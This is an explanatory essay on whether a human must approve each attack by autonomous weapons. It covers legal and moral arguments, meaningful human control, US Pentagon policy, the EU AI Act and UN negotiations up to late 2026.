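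People who oppose machine targeting on principle would reject the proposal for weapons even if such a test existed. Blanchard quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as calling the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed. But mission command could work with a fixed limit on force. The robot could change its route, speed or hiding place without asking, and it could finish an attack on a target that a person had just marked. It would not be allowed to add a target, enlarge the area or extend the time limit, even if doing so would help the mission.

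## Do law and morality require a human to decide each attack?

No general treaty rule requires a human to approve each attack. Supporters of such a rule base their case on legal judgement, responsibility and dignity. Opponents reply that robots could one day obey the law better than frightened or angry soldiers. The arguments for human approval are much stronger for weapons that target people than for weapons that shoot down missiles. Even for weapons that target people, these arguments don't show that it is enough for a human to press a button.

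### Judging an attack before anyone knows the target

The legal argument has two premises. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require an attacker to evaluate the particular situation, and only humans may make that evaluation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, defends both premises in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must determine whether the attack is lawful, and can't delegate this to a machine. In a separate submission to the United Nations, the ICRC adds that the people using a system, not the system itself, have to comply with the law.

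This puts a heavy burden on a commander who launches an autonomous weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit, when or where. According to the ICRC, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and allow for any reasonably foreseeable changes. That is manageable for a battery that fires at fast objects over an empty sea. At a busy crossroads, 40 vehicles might pass in an hour, each with or without civilians nearby, which already makes 80 possible strikes to judge.

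The type of target matters too. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, so software can recognise it from a stored profile. Other objects, such as a school where soldiers are sleeping, become military objectives only through their use, which a camera may not reveal.

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, disagrees that autonomy makes a weapon unlawful. He wrote the article in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, while teaching at the US Naval War College. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. In his view, a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus is lawful in itself if it can be used safely somewhere, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert, but sending it down a road full of civilian traffic would be unlawful.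 Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, also thinks the main question is how to regulate the weapons' use. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

Proportionality is harder to automate than distinction because it requires comparing expected harm to civilians with expected military advantage. Armies already estimate the harm with a partly mathematical method based on the weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings nearby, and Schmitt thinks a machine could do this about as reliably. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage. He proposes that a human set a limit in advance, such as a maximum expected number of civilian deaths for destroying one tank. The limit would have to be very conservative.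 Software could then adjust it, for example by raising it for a concentration of tanks or lowering it for a tank driving away from the front.

Schmitt points out that the law requires attackers to act reasonably, not perfectly. An attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen hasn't broken the rule, as long as five would not have been excessive.

A preset limit can still go wrong in ways a commander would notice. Suppose the limit is two civilian deaths per tank and ten tanks are advancing on a village. After four are destroyed, the other six stop. Software that applies the limit tank by tank could allow up to 12 more civilian deaths to destroy six tanks that may no longer threaten anyone. Better software might detect that the tanks had stopped, but it would be less likely to detect that their commander was negotiating a surrender by radio or that a ceasefire would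 start at noon. The value of destroying a tank depends on the rest of the campaign, most of which the weapon's sensors can't detect.

Neither side requires a human to approve every attack. In Schmitt's scheme, a human still judges proportionality, but earlier and for a whole class of cases. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, but allow others under strict limits, with no civilians present and a human able to step in. The two sides disagree about how far ahead, and how generally, a person can judge. The truck example in the previous section suggests that a judgement holds for as long as the facts behind it do. That was 20 seconds for a truck that might drive away, and it could be much longer for a warship far out at sea.

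Schmitt also considers the duty to take precautions the key to the whole controversy. If a remotely controlled drone would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians, and without much risk to its operator, the law forbids using the autonomous weapon. But the autonomous weapon may sometimes be the less harmful option, and a ban would then lead to more civilian deaths.

### A fighter who surrenders

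The law forbids attacks on fighters who clearly show they want to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. This protection can begin a second before a strike. The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons designed to target people, partly because of the danger to wounded and surrendering fighters.

An armed robot might correctly identify a man with a rifle in a trench, who then puts down the rifle and raises his hands. Engineers could program the robot to hold fire whenever it sees raised hands, and since the robot is replaceable, its army can accept being tricked now and then. But the man might kneel, wave a shirt or shout instead. A wounded man is even harder to recognise. On a thermal camera, someone lying motionless beside a rifle could be unconscious or taking aim. Soldiers also get this wrong, but they can call out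 to him, or remember that a grenade landed there a minute ago.

A remote operator can accept a surrender even if the drone can't recognize one. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew understood his gestures from the video. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it into captivity.

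Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that many lawful weapons can't accept a surrender either. An artillery shell can't turn back, and Schmitt notes that pilots routinely fire missiles at targets beyond visual range. But the period in which a fighter could surrender and still be killed is much shorter with a shell, perhaps 30 seconds. If a robot hunts fighters for a whole day, every attempt to surrender to it that day depends on its software. This is a good legal reason not to let a machine search for people to attack, but not a reason to require human approval for each shot at an incoming missile, which has nobody in it to surrender.

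### Can a machine kill wrongly without anyone being to blame?

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does wrong and no human can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that the maker of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings.

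Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have already surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- **The programmer** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and can't foresee all its choices.
- **The commander** sent the weapon out but didn't choose its victims. The more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
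- **The machine** can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

He adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. Using the weapon is therefore wrong if nobody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.

Schmitt replies that a human always decides how to program the weapon and where to use it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. Commanders are also guilty if they send a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters into a place where the two mix. Their superiors are guilty if they knew about this, or should have known, and did nothing. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone.

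This deals with malice and recklessness, but not with honest mistakes spread across several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a possible case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions about its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands its limits and feels answerable for its behaviour. A government could declare the commander liable, but criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding the commander liable without these conditions may be unfair, and that courts may be unable to enforce it.

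Even a well-run army would cause some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. If careful testing shows that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, an army that uses it 5,000 times should expect about five such attacks, and perhaps nobody will have been careless in any of them. Artillery shells with rare hidden faults can also kill the wrong people without anyone being careless, yet few people conclude that all artillery is immoral. Sparrow's premise therefore seems too strict. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that what matters most is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. They think the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make such weapons. Somebody must then be accountable for accepting the error rate, even if nobody is to blame for a particular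 error.

Human approval doesn't guarantee that the right person takes the blame, either. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy attributed the collision to the crew's mistakes and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. Nobody who developed or introduced the system has faced any known consequences. This is the "moral crumple zone" discussed under human supervisors, and a rule that only requires a person to press a button could create many more.

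### Does a machine that kills violate its victim's dignity?

The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), asks whether a machine should make decisions about life and death at all. As DiNapoli summarises him, a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed human is accountable for it and has had enough time to deliberate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans because they lack morality and mortality. He called on countries to suspend work on autonomous weapons.

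Their reasoning starts from the premise that anyone who takes a life owes the victim at least the recognition that it is a life. Software that matches heat and shape to a target profile can't recognise this, so it treats the person as an object. That wrongs him even if he is a lawful target whom a soldier would have shot anyway.

One objection to the argument from dignity is that artillery and mines don't grasp the value of a life either. A gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 km away never considers the victims one by one. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decides to fire at that place and moment, and can ask himself whether it is worth the lives it will take. Nobody makes that decision when a mine explodes. But the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, and most countries have banned the anti-personnel kind, so pointing to mines is a poor way to defend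 other autonomous weapons. The main reason for the ban was that mines kill and maim civilians indiscriminately, so it doesn't clearly support the argument from dignity.

A harder objection is that sending soldiers for the sake of dignity could kill more civilians. If soldiers fighting through a town of 1,000 civilians would wrongly kill 30 of them, and robots would wrongly kill 10, then sending soldiers would mean 20 more deaths. Most of the townspeople would presumably prefer the robots. Human killers also don't always respect their victims' dignity. A soldier who shoots a prisoner out of hatred violates it even though he knows quite well what he is taking away.

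Dignity is a serious reason to keep machines from choosing which people to kill when an equally safe alternative exists. It seems too weak to justify many additional deaths, and it hardly applies when the target is a missile or an unoccupied radar. The same objection applies to some attacks with a human in the loop, because an operator who approves a name on a list after a few seconds gives the victim little consideration either.

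### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. In his view, it only has to do better than soldiers, not perfectly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

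Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", a piece of software between the robot's decision to attack and its weapons. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack and passes on what the sensors have detected.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the army's own rules. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
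3. The governor looks for an obligation that requires the attack, such as an order to destroy this kind of target in this area. If there isn't one, it blocks the attack, so the robot holds fire by default.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still achieve the aim.
5. If even that combination would cause too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack. Otherwise it lets the robot fire.

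Arkin also proposed a component that imitates guilt. If an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, the component then restricts which weapons the robot can use. He and his colleagues tested a prototype governor in computer simulations, one based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006. In that simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the drone from firing because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

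The example also shows the main weakness of Arkin's governor, which is that it depends on accurate information about the target. It could protect the cemetery only because the simulation labeled the place as a cemetery. If a real drone's map is out of date, or its software classifies a funeral as a military formation, the governor will apply its rules consistently but to false information, and may allow the attack. As the tests showed, recognition software can assign high confidence to wrong classifications in unfamiliar conditions.

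Critics also object that robots lack emotion. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could send robots against his own people without fearing that they would change sides. Schmitt answers that emotions have also led people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. Both arguments hold, but for different crimes. A robot with a good governor might prevent crimes that soldiers commit against orders. If the orders are themselves criminal, soldiers can refuse them, but the governor is no protection, because whoever gives the orders can also rewrite its list of prohibitions.

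In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare robots with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm. Real soldiers fall short of this ideal. Schmitt gives the example of two American fighter pilots who shot down a pair of American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, after flying close to look at them and mistaking them for Iraqi aircraft.

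In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues more broadly that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing, as well as the physical danger, which remote control already reduces. He adds that they might make it possible to fight with non-lethal weapons, since a robot doesn't need to kill an attacker in self-defense. But Riesen defends only weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war. Simpson and Müller likewise accept using robots to reduce soldiers' risk only if civilians don't unfairly bear more risk as a result.

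Nobody has yet shown that a weapon searching for people in a populated area meets these conditions, and a favourable test could easily mislead. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target 4% of the time, while robots do so 2% of the time in familiar conditions and 12% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of all cases are unfamiliar, the robots' overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%, or 4%, the same as the soldiers'. An army that tested the robots only in familiar conditions would wrongly conclude that they make mistakes half as often as soldiers.

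The number of attacks also matters. If the robots' error rate really is 2% everywhere, but they are so cheap that the army attacks 3,000 times instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 40 to 60. Some of the extra attacks may be worth making, but the army can't claim that its robots have made the war safer for civilians just because each attack is more accurate.

### What is meaningful human control?

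If human approval can be a formality, and people can sometimes judge an attack well in advance, then a rule about who presses the button regulates the wrong thing. The proposed alternative is meaningful human control, which requires humans to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. By 2014 it had become a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. That year Article 36 wrote, in a passage DiNapoli quotes, that a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, and has no other information, does not have meaningful control.

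Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most detailed philosophical account of the idea. They begin with a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for a weapon and the people around it:

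- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

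Tracking requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a weapon might hit the right vehicles throughout its trials because they all stood on burnt ground, and then attack a fire engine on similar ground.

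### The two conditions applied to one strike

Suppose a rocket launcher in a quarry has been shelling a town. A captain wants to destroy it, unless there are civilians within 50 metres. To check tracking, we can ask whether the attack would stop if two children climbed into the quarry, if the launcher's crew surrendered, or if the "launcher" turned out to be a crane. To check tracing, we can ask whether anyone both knows what the weapon's software fails to recognise and accepts that they will have to answer for the result. The table shows four ways to carry out the strike.

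| Arrangement | Does a human approve this target? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain watches live video, knows the weapon's limits and approves the shot | Yes | Met | Met |
| An operator presses "fire" when a light comes on, and neither the operator nor the software would notice children | Yes | Not met | Not met, unless someone else understands the system and accepts the blame |
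| The captain checks that the quarry is empty and sealed off, then lets the weapon attack any launcher inside it for ten minutes, knowing its limits | No | Met, as long as the quarry stays sealed | Met |
| The captain lets the weapon search the open quarry, wrongly believing that it recognises children, and the engineers who know better assume that she knows too | No | Not met | Not met |

The second arrangement has a human in the loop but no meaningful control. In the third, nobody approves the particular target, yet the control is meaningful, at least by this account. The captain has made up for the software's weakness by controlling the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the same approach for self-driving cars, such as giving a car a separate lane if it can't deal safely with cyclists.

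Asaro and others reject the third arrangement, holding that a human must start each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for planning an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person close to the attack in space and time, but doubt that following the procedures is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including how well it can obey the law in that place, whether an enemy could take over its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A general may sign a form confirming all this without being able to judge any of it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that a robot starting attacks without supervision in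 a setting as disorderly as a modern battlefield would not be under meaningful human control. That still seems right, given the evidence on unfamiliar conditions.

Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. A commander who chooses a weapon because she knows it can't spare civilians has full control of it. The two conditions are meant to make it possible to blame her, but other rules have to forbid the attack.

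### Is "meaningful" too vague to negotiate?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules after more than a dozen years of talks. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes part of the targeting software years earlier already has some control. He also considers the standard too passive, because an army could meet it by installing an off switch that nobody intends to use. Liu and Xu likewise find that people broadly share the aim but don't agree on a definition.

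Holland Michel would prefer "mindful" control, in which the user is present, attentive and aware of their own biases and tiredness. He says this is more precise and can be measured, which is doubtful because investigators can establish what an operator's screen showed and how long the operator looked at it, but can't observe whether the operator's mind was wandering. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which seems to rule out defence against a missile that arrives in seconds. His practical suggestion is better. He proposes an interface that requires an independent check for civilians before the user can approve an attack.

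The United States avoids the word "control" and refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Pentagon official told campaigners in 2023 that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch defends "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical ability to stop the weapon. The physical ability matters because an officer may correctly judge that an attack should stop but be unable to stop it. "Appropriate" is also no clearer than "meaningful", and Human Rights Watch complains that the American policy doesn't specify what level is appropriate or who decides.

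DiNapoli knows the objections to vague terms and raises several against "the loop" himself, but he still recommends meaningful human control as the Pentagon's standard for targeting. A vague principle can be useful if more specific rules accompany it, as with "reasonable care" in ordinary law. The ICRC, for example, proposes limits on the types of target, on how long and how widely a weapon may operate, and on its use near civilians. Inspectors could check most of these from a weapon's settings and mission records. But the ICRC also asks for "effective" human supervision, and negotiators would have to define "effective" too.

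## What do governments, armed forces and AI companies require?

American policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although Pentagon officials often talk as if it did. The European Union has detailed rules on human oversight of AI, but they don't cover armed forces. In November 2026, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without agreeing that it would be binding. The table compares the main rules and proposals.

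| Rule | Who must follow it | What a human must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and the American armed forces | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over force, but not approve each attack | Senior Pentagon officials, who can also change the rule |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Nobody strictly, since they are guidance | Oversee and monitor the system | Nobody |
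| US Senate committee's provisions (not law) | The Pentagon | Exercise the same judgment, with the means to supervise and stop the weapon | Congress, mainly through reports and funding |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk civilian AI | Understand the system, watch it, and override or stop it | National regulators, through fines |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons (in negotiation) | States that accept it | Undecided | Undecided |
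| An AI company's terms of use | Customers that sign them | Whatever the contract specifies | The company, by withholding its product or suing |

### Is a human "always in the loop" in American policy?

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the people who use them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. It does not prohibit weapons that pick their own targets. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. For example, a defence against drones in a dangerous area may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city.

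The Directive is more specific about testing and approval. A weapon has to perform reliably under realistic conditions. An autonomous weapon also has to pass the senior review described earlier. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research, who is replaced by the under secretary for acquisition in the review before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

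All these officials work at the Pentagon, so outsiders can't enforce the review or tell how often it happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official refused to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or the Pentagon kept the results secret.

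Officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the Directive provides a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

The official's statement is true only if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on, which is the ambiguity DiNapoli complained about. The Pentagon also says, more carefully, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

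### A September deadline and a new targeting doctrine

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, which replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the Directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a late-October NPR story from KJZZ, does not mention a new Directive, but it is about a different set of rules.

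The order gives few details of what a new version of the Directive would contain. According to the White House, the update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review the Directive every year. A weapon could meet the chain-of-command requirement with a human in, on or out of the loop, as long as the right officer had approved its use. Annual review seems sensible. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated after six months.

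According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". But the 2023 version has no such requirements, so the Pentagon would have to add them. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

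A revised Pentagon doctrine on choosing targets gives a better idea of the military's plans. The Pentagon approved it in April without announcing it, according to a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a human initiating actions. It forecasts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The human would therefore move from in the loop to on it, a monitoring role that people perform badly, and perhaps out of the loop altogether.

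The authors warn against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but don't provide any. Doctrine tells commanders how to plan and fight, but it doesn't replace the Directive's rules on weapons. A Pentagon official responded to the report that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement about current AI doesn't contradict the passages on autonomy, which are about the future. But the Pentagon can hardly present human approval as a permanent principle if its own planners expect to give it up.

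The doctrine also has new guidance on reducing harm to civilians. Shortly before its approval, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. According to NOTUS, the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who sees only the same label can't catch such a mistake. Bloomberg reports that some targeting experts would like more automation in target checks. For example, software could compare each target with public maps and flag mismatches, giving the human reviewer some independent evidence.

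### Ten AI projects and six tenets

In 2021 the Pentagon also issued a memo with six "responsible AI" tenets for its AI projects in general. They stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how well projects follow the tenets. KJZZ reports that the GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

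Most of the project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

The last figure may be the least worrying, because a careful team should find some risks in any weapon or targeting tool. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are a bigger concern, since an unmonitored system could become less accurate without anyone noticing. But these figures can't be extended to the whole department, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, the officials were describing their own work, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

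Nobody can enforce the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are in a memo, not a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about them could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, about one person for every 100 projects. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the understaffing and define more clearly what its AI oversight office has to do. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22. Hegseth had said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

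### What Congress may put into law

A law would be harder to ignore than a memo, and the Pentagon couldn't repeal it by itself. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It would keep the standard of appropriate human judgment and make the existing review process a legal requirement. A weapon would need to:

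- let a human operator supervise it and intervene or shut it down
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give the people controlling it enough monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. That is right, because the list, though quite detailed, covers what the machine must offer its operator and not what the operator must do with it. An officer who approved a target after 20 seconds would apparently comply. The record-keeping rule could be the most useful part, since it would let investigators see what the software based its choice on.

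The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That could take hundreds of trials for each weapon, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

The provisions may not become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed because it needed 60 votes and the result was 50 to 46. By mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact a bill before January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the next Congress has to start again. The provisions would still have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote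 the bill on which the provisions are largely based, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

The defence bill could also affect the Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the military's drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's first operations. Congress must authorise a command of this type. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command, but in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the idea as weak. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

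The new command doesn't change what a human must do before an attack, because its weapons would still have to comply with the Directive. But its mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build affordable unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. A four-star headquarters with that mission will probably press for quick reviews, while the offices that test weapons and teach responsible AI are short of money or staff.

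### Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Britain may be reconsidering whether people must choose targets, but the evidence is thin. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, on the Russian news site 72news.ru, mentions in a single line a *Financial Times* report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. The change might be smaller than it sounds, because Britain had already accepted, on paper, that a weapon could select a target within limits set by a person. A 2022 British defence ministry policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or just setting limits on its operation in advance.

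China's official position sounds more restrictive than it is. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China said the talks should address autonomous weapons with five basic characteristics: they are lethal, operate with no human involvement at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. Almost no army would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would take a weapon outside the description. A second Chinese paper in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable kinds. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites research on thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests, which found that China is developing prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets.

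Russia is more open about its priorities. It has argued at the UN that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

Israel has said at the UN talks that human judgment will always be part of the use of autonomous weapons. Like the American standard, this doesn't specify when a human has to exercise that judgment or for how long. Israel's stated rule for Lavender is stricter because it requires analysts to examine each target independently, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

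Ukraine's practice is better known than its official policy. Its operators may keep a human in the loop because that works best with current technology, not because a rule requires it. If so, the practice could change quickly when the software improves.

Voluntary agreements haven't brought these countries together either. Hiebert reports that at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration committing them to human responsibility throughout a system's life. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused, although the United States had signed a similar document in 2024. Signatories face no penalty for breaking the commitment.

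### The EU's rules for civilian AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives more detail on what a human supervisor must do than any of these military policies. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If an army lends its surveillance drone to the police for a search, the Act can apply to that use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. Suppliers must design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary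 competence, training and authority. Once these duties apply, regulators can fine a company that breaks them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

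So a police force may need two people to confirm a face match before questioning someone, while the Act doesn't apply to an army that uses similar software to choose whom to attack. The EU had a legal reason for the exclusion, since its treaties leave national security to the member states, but the exclusion doesn't show that armies need less human oversight. Most of the Article 14 duties would make sense for targeting software. A missile-defence crew could meet most of them before an attack by learning the system's limits, although the crew might have no time to override the system's first shot.

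Although the Act requires that a person be able to override the system, it doesn't guarantee that they will do so when they should, so Green's criticism of oversight policies applies here too.

### Two more years of UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At a conference in Geneva in November, the convention's members instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the group can recommend a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible.

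The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, because it wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding treaty immediately. In October, 163 states had backed a call for such negotiations in a General Assembly committee. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what most members want.

It is unclear which states held out in November, but the main opponents have been open about their views for years. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a piece on the 2023 Directive from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists ten countries that had consistently resisted a binding treaty, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Britain, India and Turkey.

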